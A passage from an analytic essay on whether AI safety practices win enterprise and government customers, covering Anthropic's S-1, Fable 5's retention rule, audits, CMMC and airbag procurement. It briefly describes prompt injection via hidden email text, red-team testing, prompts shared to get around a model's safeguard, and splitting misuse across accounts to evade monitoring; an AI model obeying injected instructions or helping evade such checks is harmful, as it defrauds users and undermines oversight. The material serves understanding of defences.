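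The engineers worry most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a fraudster could write in white letters at the bottom of an email that the agent should approve a $900 refund. If the agent obeys one such email in 200, a fraudster who sends 400 has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.995^{400}$), unless the bank's staff catch the bad proposals. The engineers also look for wrong actions that involve no attacker, such as refunding the wrong customer. To pass, the developer has to train its model to resist hidden instructions, and it will usually give the better model to all its customers. This demand probably helps outsiders more than any of the bank's others, because criminals will also find it harder to turn other companies' agents against the public.

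The bank may end up using the same model through a supplier it approved years ago. Forrester warns that any software vendor can switch overnight to a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5, before its customers have assessed the model. It advises companies to make vendors disclose which models they use, where data goes and what guardrails apply, and to ask important vendors for their plans over the next 12 to 24 months. If many companies did this, AI developers would get questions about their models from software vendors as well as direct customers.

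### Standards for agents and the insurers behind them

Accountants developed SOC 2 before companies had AI agents that could send payments or delete files, and newer standards try to cover such agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that combines certification with insurance, created one called AIUC-1. A company seeking the certificate must let outside testers attack its agent, and must repeat the tests regularly to keep it. Among other things, the testers attempt prompt injection and try to make the agent leak data or produce harmful outputs.

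AIUC-1 also calls for safeguards against using the agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk than the bank's other paperwork does. But the company seeking the certificate has often built its agent on a frontier developer's model. It can add a filter to its own product, but it can't protect the developer's weights from theft or test the underlying model before the developer releases it.

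Insurance could make it profitable to meet such a standard. Suppose an insurer covers an agent for up to $20 million and expects a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so its expected annual payout is $200,000. If the certified safeguards reduce that chance to 0.6%, the expected payout falls to $120,000. The insurer can then offer a discount of up to $80,000, which might cover the cost of testing.

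By the same calculation, the insurer has almost no financial reason to reward a company for removing a catastrophic risk. Suppose the agent also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the insurer will never pay more than $20 million for one attack, so this risk adds only $2,000 a year to its expected payout.

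Some insurers prefer to leave AI out of their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If the bank's insurer adds one, the bank must find separate cover, ask the developer to carry some, or accept the risk. Other insurers cover narrow failures that they can measure. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for AI products that perform worse than promised, which a developer can buy only after measuring how well its product performs.

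Anthropic warned in its share-sale prospectus (S-1), filed on October 26, 2026, that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The bank can reasonably demand insurance against bad refunds, but perhaps no developer could meet a demand for insurance against mass harm.

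### What decides between suppliers that pass

Most of the bank's demands are minimum requirements. If three developers all have a clean SOC 2 report and acceptable data terms, the bank will probably pick whichever agent handles complaints best for the money. All three still had to do the security work to be considered. Product safety can therefore be essential for making sales even if it is rarely the reason one frontier developer beats another.

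Surveys of corporate buyers can easily obscure how much safety affects what they buy. Nearly every manager will agree that security is "very important" when they don't have to give up anything for it. A better survey would ask managers to rank security against accuracy and price, or ask why they dropped their last supplier. It would also ask about data protection and testing for dangerous capabilities separately, because a manager who ticks "safety" may mean only the first. Surveys deserve much less weight when the sponsor profits from the finding, as a security software company does when buyers say they are worried about security, or an investor in an AI developer does when buyers say they prefer that developer.

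Payment records are more reliable about what companies bought, though they don't include reasons. Data from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The data don't establish that Anthropic's stand on surveillance and weapons won it customers, even though the change came two months after its public break with the Pentagon. They cover only Ramp's own clients, many of whom could have chosen Claude for writing software.

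Anthropic's prospectus shows how fast that business grew. In the 12 months to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). More than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million. The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spent roughly $900, including those who cut back or left. Anthropic already had a reputation for caution a year earlier, so this alone can't explain a ninefold increase. More capable models and agents that use far more computing power seem to explain it much better.

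The company's account of how it finds customers also begins with usefulness. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the prospectus as calling individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude push their employers to adopt it. At the bank, a programmer who uses Claude at home might ask her manager for a company account. The security team then reviews a product that its colleagues already want. The team can still say no, but the request is unlikely to have begun with a search for a safer supplier.

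The New Republic adds that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If Microsoft is one of them, some of this revenue presumably comes from companies that use Claude inside Microsoft's products and may never have compared Anthropic's safety practices with other developers'.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety both as part of the company's identity and as a cost. On the opening page, the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, and links this structure to its commitment to AI safety. That might reassure a cautious customer, but it is not evidence that safety wins sales. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over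 security concerns. The company also warned that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model after customers had begun using it, at considerable expense.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies use a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong, so these warnings are weak evidence about how many sales Anthropic lost. They show that its lawyers thought the possibility serious enough to disclose.

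Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for his newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic says slowing AI development has to be an industry-wide effort. A company that expected caution to win customers would have less need to wait for its rivals, although a long pause would be expensive even if its customers strongly approved.

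### Coding, price and computing capacity

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes corporate demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to its ability to reason through many steps of software development. A team that can use it to finish a project in two weeks instead of six has a reason to buy it, whatever the team thinks of Anthropic's views on AI risk. Reliability is part of the appeal because code that fails is worth little. Some of what looks like capability is therefore also product safety.

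Price can lead customers away from a safety-focused vendor. Forrester reports that some organizations had already pulled back from Claude Code because of its cost. An AI consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, though this account is secondhand. Matt Rogers, who runs the home-appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open-source models were just as good.

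A safety advantage would have to be worth a lot to outweigh a large price difference. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that it reads and $50 per million that it writes. If the bank's agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 for each complaint, a complaint costs $1.50, and three million complaints cost $4.5 million a year. A competitor at half the price would save the bank $2.25 million a year. To stay with Anthropic on safety grounds alone, the bank's managers would have to believe that Anthropic's safety advantage was worth more than that.

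Developers also need enough computing capacity to serve the customers they win, and they often have to reserve it years before they know the demand. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally that puts Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centers at up to $807 billion over the next decade, though some are conditional. If a developer reserves too little, it has to ration its service or let it slow down, and some customers will leave. A competitor with spare capacity might then gain sales that observers would wrongly credit to its better safety policies.

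### The safeguards that came with Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable is available to the public and has more safeguards, while Mythos is available only to approved users. Two of the new safeguards were easy for business customers to notice.

One safeguard blocks some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and can pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that a cautious setting would catch some harmless requests. Forrester predicted that the first document most corporate security teams shared would be a list of prompts for getting around the safeguard. Many of those teams legitimately attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses, so they, like the Pentagon, see a refusal as a fault in the product.

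The data-retention rule caused more trouble. Anthropic required that every prompt and answer for both models be stored for 30 days, even when customers used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Forrester pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, and that those companies couldn't opt out. Customers without such agreements saw no change, according to Anthropic's help page.

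The company made the rule to monitor for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker can divide a task among many sessions and accounts. One account might ask how to map a company's network, another how to exploit a particular server, and a third for a program that copies files. Each request could be innocent, and a system that discards each request after checking it cannot connect them. Stored records can also reveal that an account's password has been stolen, for example when an account that normally drafts contracts starts probing servers at night.

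This explanation is plausible and fits the rest of the policy. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise. Forrester noticed that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order about sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested that customers might now associate safety monitoring with government access. A bank's lawyers would ask about the match, though it is weak evidence of a connection because the order covers models and not customers' prompts.

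Anthropic says most of the companies it consulted understood the value of retention. Their objections, in its account, concerned who would hold and read the data:

- A company that adds another holder of sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers, change contracts and arrange new audits.
- Strict rules govern who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so an Anthropic employee who reviewed a suspicious conversation might be reading something forbidden to outsiders.
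- Regulated companies weren't sure that Anthropic's automated monitoring met their regulators' standards.

Eligible customers could already add their own encryption keys and get records of access to their data, but Anthropic still kept the data. Secrecy also mattered outside regulated industries. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

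So customers were defending product safety against a catastrophic-risk practice. Zero retention protects the bank and its clients from leaks. Retention helps protect strangers from cyberattacks and weapons, although it also helps the bank when a thief steals an employee's password. Much of the rule's benefit therefore went to third parties, while the customer bore most of the burden.

### How the rule changed

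Anthropic acknowledged in a company report that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

Competitors didn't adopt the same rule, and OpenAI announced zero retention for its own models in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the replacement was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as backing away from the rule after customers pushed back. Anthropic didn't dispute that there had been significant pushback. Kate Jensen, its head of the Americas,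 told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

The new system, which Anthropic began rolling out in late November, still requires data to be stored for 30 days, but the customer can keep it in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored data from time to time for signs of serious misuse. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert, but Jon Turow, who leads its safeguards for these models, told Metz that the company can't see the related data.

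Compared with zero retention, this arrangement keeps much of the safety benefit. A bank that learns of a stolen password has a strong reason to act on the alert, and its staff know better than Anthropic's which behavior is unusual. The arrangement is probably weaker than the original rule in two situations. If the customer itself is misusing the model, the detailed warning goes to the people responsible. If an attacker spreads a task across several companies' accounts, Anthropic may struggle to connect alerts whose contents it can't read. During a gap of almost three months, eligible customers could also use Fable without any stored record.

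Moreira Tomei and colleagues expect customers to favor a lower-risk supplier and competitors to copy it. In this case OpenAI offered the opposite, and Anthropic, the more cautious supplier, gave up part of its safeguard. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI's offer caused the change, because Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was already developing the new system. Customers' complaints might have been enough. Either way, within three months commercial pressure changed a practice meant partly to prevent catastrophes.

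The pressure also led to a better design. More than 100 customers helped with the new system, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. In comments that Anthropic chose to publish, one partner firm said it could now use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it previously couldn't, and Wells Fargo emphasized that it would keep its own logs under its own keys. These customers had accepted monitoring and were glad to have control of their data. Their comments support the claim that product safety sells, and suggest that a developer can sometimes make a catastrophic-risk practice acceptable by removing the burden it places on customers.

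Competition may make such compromises harder. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its systems process them. If customers come to expect this privacy, developers will have to build misuse detection into the private system or do without it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the original rule cost. The company discusses the problem on page 49 of its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, who lists it among several reasons for slower growth in the third quarter. The others are customers' dislike of recent Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI, and possibly a seasonal dip. Even so, revenue grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. Many customers who rejected retention could have kept using Opus, so Anthropic may have lost upgrades more often than whole accounts. If 5% of its 1,900 largest customers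 had each spent $1 million less a year, the rule would have cost Anthropic $95 million a year, a large sum for one safeguard but well under 1% of the company's revenue.

### Comparing like with like

A fair test would offer purchasing managers two models with the same capability, price and capacity, and vary only the developer's safety practices. Researchers could run this as an experiment in which managers choose repeatedly between pairs of realistic offers. Some pairs would differ in data protection, some in whether the developer had tested for weapons risks, and some only in price. The choices about price make it possible to express the others in dollars:

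$$V = D \cdot \frac{\ln\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-h}{h}\right)}$$

Here $V$ is what the safety practice is worth to the average buyer and $w$ is the share of managers who choose the offer that includes it. $D$ is the price difference in the pairs that differ only in price, and $h$ is the share who choose the more expensive offer in those pairs. (The formula assumes a standard statistical model of choice, in which each extra dollar matters equally.)

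Suppose 30% of managers pick an offer that costs $500,000 more, perhaps because they didn't read it carefully. If 80% prefer the offer with better data protection, that protection is worth about $820,000 to them. If only 52% prefer the offer with the weapons test, the test is worth about $47,000. These results would support a developer's investment in security, but $47,000 per customer would fund very little weapons testing unless the developer had thousands of such customers.

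Managers in an experiment don't spend their employer's money, so evidence from real purchases would be stronger. Anthropic's retention rule comes close to a natural experiment because it affected only customers with zero-retention agreements. Suppose that after an earlier launch those customers moved 35% of their spending to the new model within two months, while other customers moved 40%. If the figures for Fable 5 were 10% and 45%, the gap would have grown from 5 percentage points to 35, so the rule would have reduced uptake among the affected customers by roughly 30 points. Anthropic could repeat the calculation for September, when it lifted the rule, but it released Fable 5.1 the same day, and a better model would also have attracted customers.

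That comparison would measure sales lost to a safeguard. To find sales that a safeguard won, researchers would need the scoresheets and emails of purchasing committees, especially from close decisions where the losing product was just as good and no more expensive. They should also look for purchases that never reached a committee because the security team ruled a developer out. A study of finalists alone would underestimate how much safety matters, because every developer in it would already have passed the security team's review.

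## Whether buyers can check what sellers claim

In an experiment on purchasing managers, the researcher can guarantee that each offer is described accurately, but a real manager often has only the developer's word. If buyers can't tell which developers are careful, they have no reason to pay extra for care, even if they want it.

### Why hidden quality drives out careful sellers

The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. As they leave the market, average quality falls, and so does the price buyers will offer.

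Suppose half the developers selling some AI tool are careful and half are careless. The careful version costs $850,000 to supply and is worth $1 million to a buyer. The careless version costs $500,000 and is worth $600,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $800,000. A careful developer would lose $50,000 on every sale at that price, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Once buyers realize that only the careless version remains, they will pay no more than $600,000. Buyers would have paid enough to cover the cost of the careful version, but no seller could prove that it was offering one.

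An outside audit could prove to buyers that a developer is careful. The careful developer could then charge $1 million and make $150,000 per sale before paying the auditor. If it were careless instead, it could charge $600,000 and make $100,000, so being careful is more profitable only if the audit costs less than $50,000 per sale.

Buyers can partly rely on reputation to judge product safety. A bank will probably learn within weeks whether its AI agent pays the wrong refunds, and it can warn other banks. But a customer could use a model for years without learning whether the developer tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Economists call this a credence quality, meaning one that buyers can't judge even after using the product. Many practices meant to reduce catastrophic risk are like this, so a buyer who requires them needs another way to check that the developer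 follows them.

### What vendors disclose when governments ask

Some cities try to get the missing information by sending vendors the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, which has 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers separately scored the answers on a three-point scale for how much they disclosed, then settled their disagreements.

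Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a performance measure but gave no number. Others gave a number that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a city couldn't compare two products even when both vendors had answered.

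The interviews suggest why vendors leave parts of the sheets blank. The coalition publishes many of the completed sheets in a searchable registry, and several vendors treated theirs as advertising. They also worried that competitors would use public records laws to get whatever they told a government. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge." A careful vendor may therefore leave the same boxes blank as a careless one, so the buyer can't tell them apart, just as Akerlof's used-car buyer can't tell a good car from a bad one.

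The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, and nobody in the process systematically checks whether the disclosures are true. The coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete. The vendors interviewed had at most 200 employees, so the study gives little evidence about what a frontier developer would tell a large customer under a confidentiality agreement. However, large vendors have the same reasons to be vague, and they probably have more legal help in doing so.

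Kuehnert and colleagues think the sheets work better as the start of a conversation. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave honest but imperfect answers because it knew the questions weren't a trap. In Johnson and colleagues' separate city interviews, a vendor admitted where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep them out of those places. That improved safety, although it depended on the vendor's goodwill.

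### Purchases that nobody reviews

Good questions only help if someone who would ask them reviews the purchase. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found that AI arrived as gifts and as new features in software the city already used, as well as through the card purchases and borrowed contracts already described. Employees in several cities struggled to turn such features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of discomfort with its AI notetaker.

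Zick and colleagues found similar gaps when they spoke to officials with experience of AI purchasing rules in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. One government bought a system for managing welfare cases without an AI review because nobody had thought of it as AI, even though the software used AI to prioritize claims for caseworkers. A city used cameras and AI to study parking in a heavily policed neighborhood, and the project cost too little to require the full purchasing process, although price is a poor guide to how many people a system can affect.

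Reviewers also need the power to stop a purchase. When a vendor told one city's technology director that basic performance information was proprietary, she used her authority under city policy to refuse the purchase. Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though vendors had failed to meet those cities' standards.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without formal competition. Nineteen interviews can't establish the proportion, and they recruited participants through personal contacts, mostly in larger cities. Small cities may well review AI less, since their employees more often said they felt behind.

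### Checklists and the people who use them

A checklist can help a reviewer remember what to ask, but the reviewer still has to understand the answer. Zick and colleagues compare this to aviation, where a checklist makes a pilot safer but doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane. One privacy specialist asked Johnson and colleagues how her department was supposed to know whether a vendor's R-squared value, a measure of how well a model fits data, was good.

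One of their examples is software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Suppose its predictions are wrong for 200 of every 1,000 Black defendants and the same share of white defendants. A vendor could truthfully report equal accuracy, and a purchasing officer might mark the bias requirement as met. An expert would ask what kind of errors the software makes, because it is discriminatory if it wrongly labels Black defendants dangerous and white defendants safe.

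The engineering association IEEE has a voluntary standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119-2025, which covers the process from defining the problem through evaluating vendors and products to monitoring the contract. It gives inexperienced buyers a sensible order of work, and vendors would face more consistent questions if many governments used it. But it doesn't set a level of safety that every product must reach, so a buyer can follow it faithfully and still accept a bad answer from a vendor.

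### The Pentagon's attempt to replace self-assessment

The Department of Defense has spent years trying to replace contractors' own assurances with outside checks. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers ordinary computer security, but anyone trying to verify AI safety would face similar difficulties.

By 2019, defense contractors that held sensitive unclassified information had to apply 110 security controls from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, and they largely assessed their own compliance. That year, the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors weren't applying required controls consistently. According to the Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110, and an outside consultant later put the score at −142. The company settled the case for $4.6 million in 2025.

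The department introduced CMMC in 2020 and later simplified it to three levels (Smith, 2026, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). Level 1 requires basic safeguards, Level 2 requires all 110 controls, and Level 3 adds protection against advanced attackers. For much of Level 2, an accredited outside firm would examine the contractor every three years. A contractor may sincerely believe that all its staff use multi-factor authentication, but an assessor can test this by checking ten accounts.

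The Pentagon began phasing in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in November 2025 with self-assessments. Outside assessments were to start on November 10, 2026 and expand a year later. But according to Smith, about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2. Host (2026) reported in May, in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, that only 103 firms could assess them. On a three-year cycle, each firm would have to complete about 259 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. One industry executive told Host that only about 1% of the companies needing Level 2 had it.

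Cost was the main complaint. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a five-person company told Congress it had been quoted just under $200,000. That included preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee, so part of it was for security the company should already have had. The head of the Small Business Administration put the cost at up to $600,000, according to GovConWire.

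On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, which the present administration calls the Department of War, suspended the outside assessments before they became mandatory. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) said the costs were forcing innovative companies out of defense work. Contractors still have to protect the data and assess themselves, and the government will examine some of them. According to Byte Back (2026), a companion memo told officials to remove the outside-assessment requirements from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change.

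SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. Contractors bear the program's cost, so their support is unsurprising. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also criticized CMMC for focusing on a company's security at a single point in time. A task force had proposed short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in force when Congress held a hearing on November 18.

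The department stopped before outside assessments became a general requirement, so the program can't show whether they would have prevented many breaches. But the threat of losing contracts did persuade some companies to prepare. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, which sells these assessments, in which most respondents had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. Surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which also have products to sell, found that contractors' confidence in their compliance had risen while their ability to prove it had fallen behind (Kovacs 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). If these surveys are right, the department has gone back to relying on contractors' confidence just as that confidence has become less reliable.

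The practical objections to CMMC are much weaker for frontier developers. There are only a handful of these developers, so a few assessors could cover them all, and a cost of $600,000 is trivial to a company with quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. However, dangerous-capability testing has no list as settled as the 110 agreed controls that CMMC assessors had to check. The suspension also shows the risk of relying on one buyer's requirement, since companies that had paid for certification lost much of the advantage it gave them when the department stopped asking for it.

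### When a broken promise becomes a false claim

The federal False Claims Act makes a contractor's assurances more believable because some lies can be very expensive. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't defend itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. An invoice with the right price can still be false if the company conceals that it broke a contract term important enough to affect payment.

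The defense contractor ILC Dover and a related company agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million to settle False Claims Act allegations, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 they failed to apply required security controls, lacked required security plans for long periods, and submitted inaccurate assessments. It also alleged that they stored sensitive documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met federal standards. The government didn't identify any cyberattack or data breach. Companies can therefore have to pay for misrepresenting precautions even if no accident happens, which is very useful when an accident would be a catastrophe.

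The law changes the first section's condition for a safety practice to pay. Let $F$ be what the seller owes under the act, and suppose for simplicity that the government can prove its case whenever it discovers that the practice is missing:

$$p \cdot (R + F) > C$$

In the earlier example, the contract was worth $1 million and the chance of discovery was one in five, so the risk of losing the contract alone justified spending up to $200,000 on safety. If the government's loss is the full price, $F$ is $3 million and the limit rises to $800,000.

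The act also raises $p$, because employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Mondaq counts 1,297 new such cases in fiscal year 2025. An engineer who knows her employer skipped a promised test has information that no purchasing officer could get from a questionnaire, and a financial reason to reveal it.

But the broken promise has to be material, meaning that it could affect the government's decision to pay. OMB's 2025 memorandum on truthful and neutral AI calls compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", and a Mondaq article suggests that OMB chose those words with the False Claims Act in mind. This wording helps the government, although the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label is relevant but not decisive. If officials know about a violation and keep paying, a court may reasonably conclude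 that it wasn't material.

Vague promises are the larger problem for AI safety. A promise such as "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to prove false. GSA's final clause is better because it requires reasonable efforts at accuracy, but a developer could defend a wide range of conduct as reasonable. An investigator can check a specific promise, such as "We ran these four tests on this version before release, and the attached results are complete." A buyer who wants to rely on the act should therefore ask for specific facts, even though a developer's lawyers will prefer vaguer wording.

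The False Claims Act does little for customers other than the government, or for third parties. It protects federal money, so a bank misled by a seller would have to sue for breach of contract or fraud instead. Damages under the act depend on the government's loss, so a third party harmed by a cyberattack can't use it to recover their own losses.

### Why a model is harder to check than a network

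Davies's complaint about checks at a single point in time applies even more strongly to AI. A three-year certificate would outlast several generations of models. A system can also get worse without any change to the model. Zick and colleagues give the example of software that detects tumors in scans. If doctors begin screening younger patients, the software will process images unlike those it was trained on, and its old accuracy figures may no longer hold. Both checklists they studied recommend monitoring after purchase, but neither specifies what to measure or how often.

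Sellers often don't know the answers to buyers' questions either. Vendors that build on models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't describe training data they had never seen. Small resellers to the federal government have the same problem. The GSA clause requires them to make best efforts to check the developer but doesn't give them any more access to it. Mondaq warned that under the March draft, each of a reseller's invoices could have become a separate false claim if the developer broke the rules.

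Direct testing avoids the need to trust anyone's paperwork, but a test can rule out only fairly common failures. If an agency tries $n$ realistic requests and sees no failure, the highest failure rate $f$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

$$(1 - f)^n = 0.05$$

which is approximately $f = 3/n$. After 1,000 perfect answers, the model might still fail 0.3% of the time. With a million requests a month, that would mean up to 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. An attacker will look for the requests that nobody tested.

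Buyers tend to measure what is easy to count. Asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. Catastrophic risk is even harder to measure because nobody can safely observe a catastrophe. Testers have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods, and a model that appears safe on those tests might still help a real attacker.

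Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them. GSA's March draft would have let the government use secret tests, and Mondaq objected that the government could stop using a vendor's product without showing the vendor the results or giving it any way to challenge the method. A buyer could keep the exact questions secret but publish what it tests for and how it scores the answers. After the test, it could also show the vendor a few examples the model failed.

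### Checking once for many buyers

Most buyers can't afford to investigate a frontier developer, but they could share an investigation. In the example at the start of this section, taking care was profitable only if the audit cost less than $50,000 per sale. A $2 million audit costs $200,000 per sale if ten customers rely on it and $20,000 if a hundred do.

State legislation can help create audits that every buyer can use. Illinois's SB 315 covers outside audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 covers a registry of AI auditors. If a law requires an audit, a developer can't avoid a bad result by skipping it. But a developer that picks and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. A public registry could help buyers find out who the auditors are and whether others have complained about them.

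Zick and colleagues had raised this problem in 2024, when they asked who would verify that the experts were experts. They suggested certifying them and agreeing on what an AI audit consists of, as accountants have done for financial audits. Until that happens, two audits with the same name may involve very different work. A registry alone wouldn't tell a buyer whether the auditor ran its own tests on the model or only read the developer's account of them. (Evaluators stationed inside a developer could see more, and a later section considers them.)

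Governments can also share tests. Under OMB's 2024 rules, agencies could accept documents from the US AI Safety Institute as part of a vendor's evidence, so one set of results could serve many purchases. Several employees told Johnson and colleagues that they wanted someone to vet AI systems for them, perhaps through independent certification. A government laboratory could also examine methods that vendors refuse to describe on a public form and tell buyers only its conclusions, if the law let it keep the developer's secrets. But if every agency relied on the same tests, they could all miss the same problems, so agencies should still test the product on their own work.

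Shared results go out of date when the developer changes the model, so buyers also need to hear about changes. The GSA clause requires several kinds of notice. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that contracts cover approval of updates, stable behavior in critical functions, and a way to tell users when the system starts to behave differently. The proposal is conceptual and hasn't been tested on real purchases.

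A benefits agency could keep 500 old questions with answers that its staff have checked. When the vendor gives notice of a new model, the agency could run the questions through it and ask the vendor about any answers that got worse. A right to refuse the update would give the agency more protection, but could also leave it using a model with a known security flaw. A better contract would let the vendor install urgent security fixes immediately and give the agency time to test everything else.

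## Whether any buyer is large enough to change what developers do for everyone

A buyer that can check a developer's claims still has to spend enough for the developer to care about losing its business. Most AI buyers are small compared with a frontier developer, but small buyers have sometimes helped to change a whole market. US governments tried to do this through their purchases of cars, office equipment and buildings. Their experience suggests that a modest purchase can spread a change that is cheap and that other customers would also like. It does much less to spread an expensive change, and for AI developers the greatest burden is often delay.

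### Airbags

In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) canceled a rule that would have required carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. The airbag industry, already short of orders, nearly disappeared. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, the head of NHTSA, Raymond Peck, then tried to save airbags by having the government buy them. General Motors and Chrysler weren't interested. Ford was, and it was still paying for an idle pilot airbag plant. The General Services Administration asked for bids on 5,000 compact cars with a driver's airbag, and Ford supplied them in the 1985 model year.

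GSA's order for about 5,000 airbag cars was about a tenth of its annual purchases, which Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) put at about 50,000 vehicles. The order mattered far less to Ford, which was likely to sell about 350,000 of the two models concerned in the following year. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's auditors, put the extra cost at $1,050 per car, and NHTSA paid the total of about $5.25 million. At the delivery ceremony, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped that private businesses would buy such cars too (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, Dole, 1985).

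Few private buyers chose airbags at first. Ford had hoped that private fleets would bring the total to 35,000 cars, and it offered the airbag to the public as an $830 option. By May 1987 it had sold 1,453. GSA bought none in 1986 because it couldn't agree on a price with Ford, but it later ordered 1,500 more cars for $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

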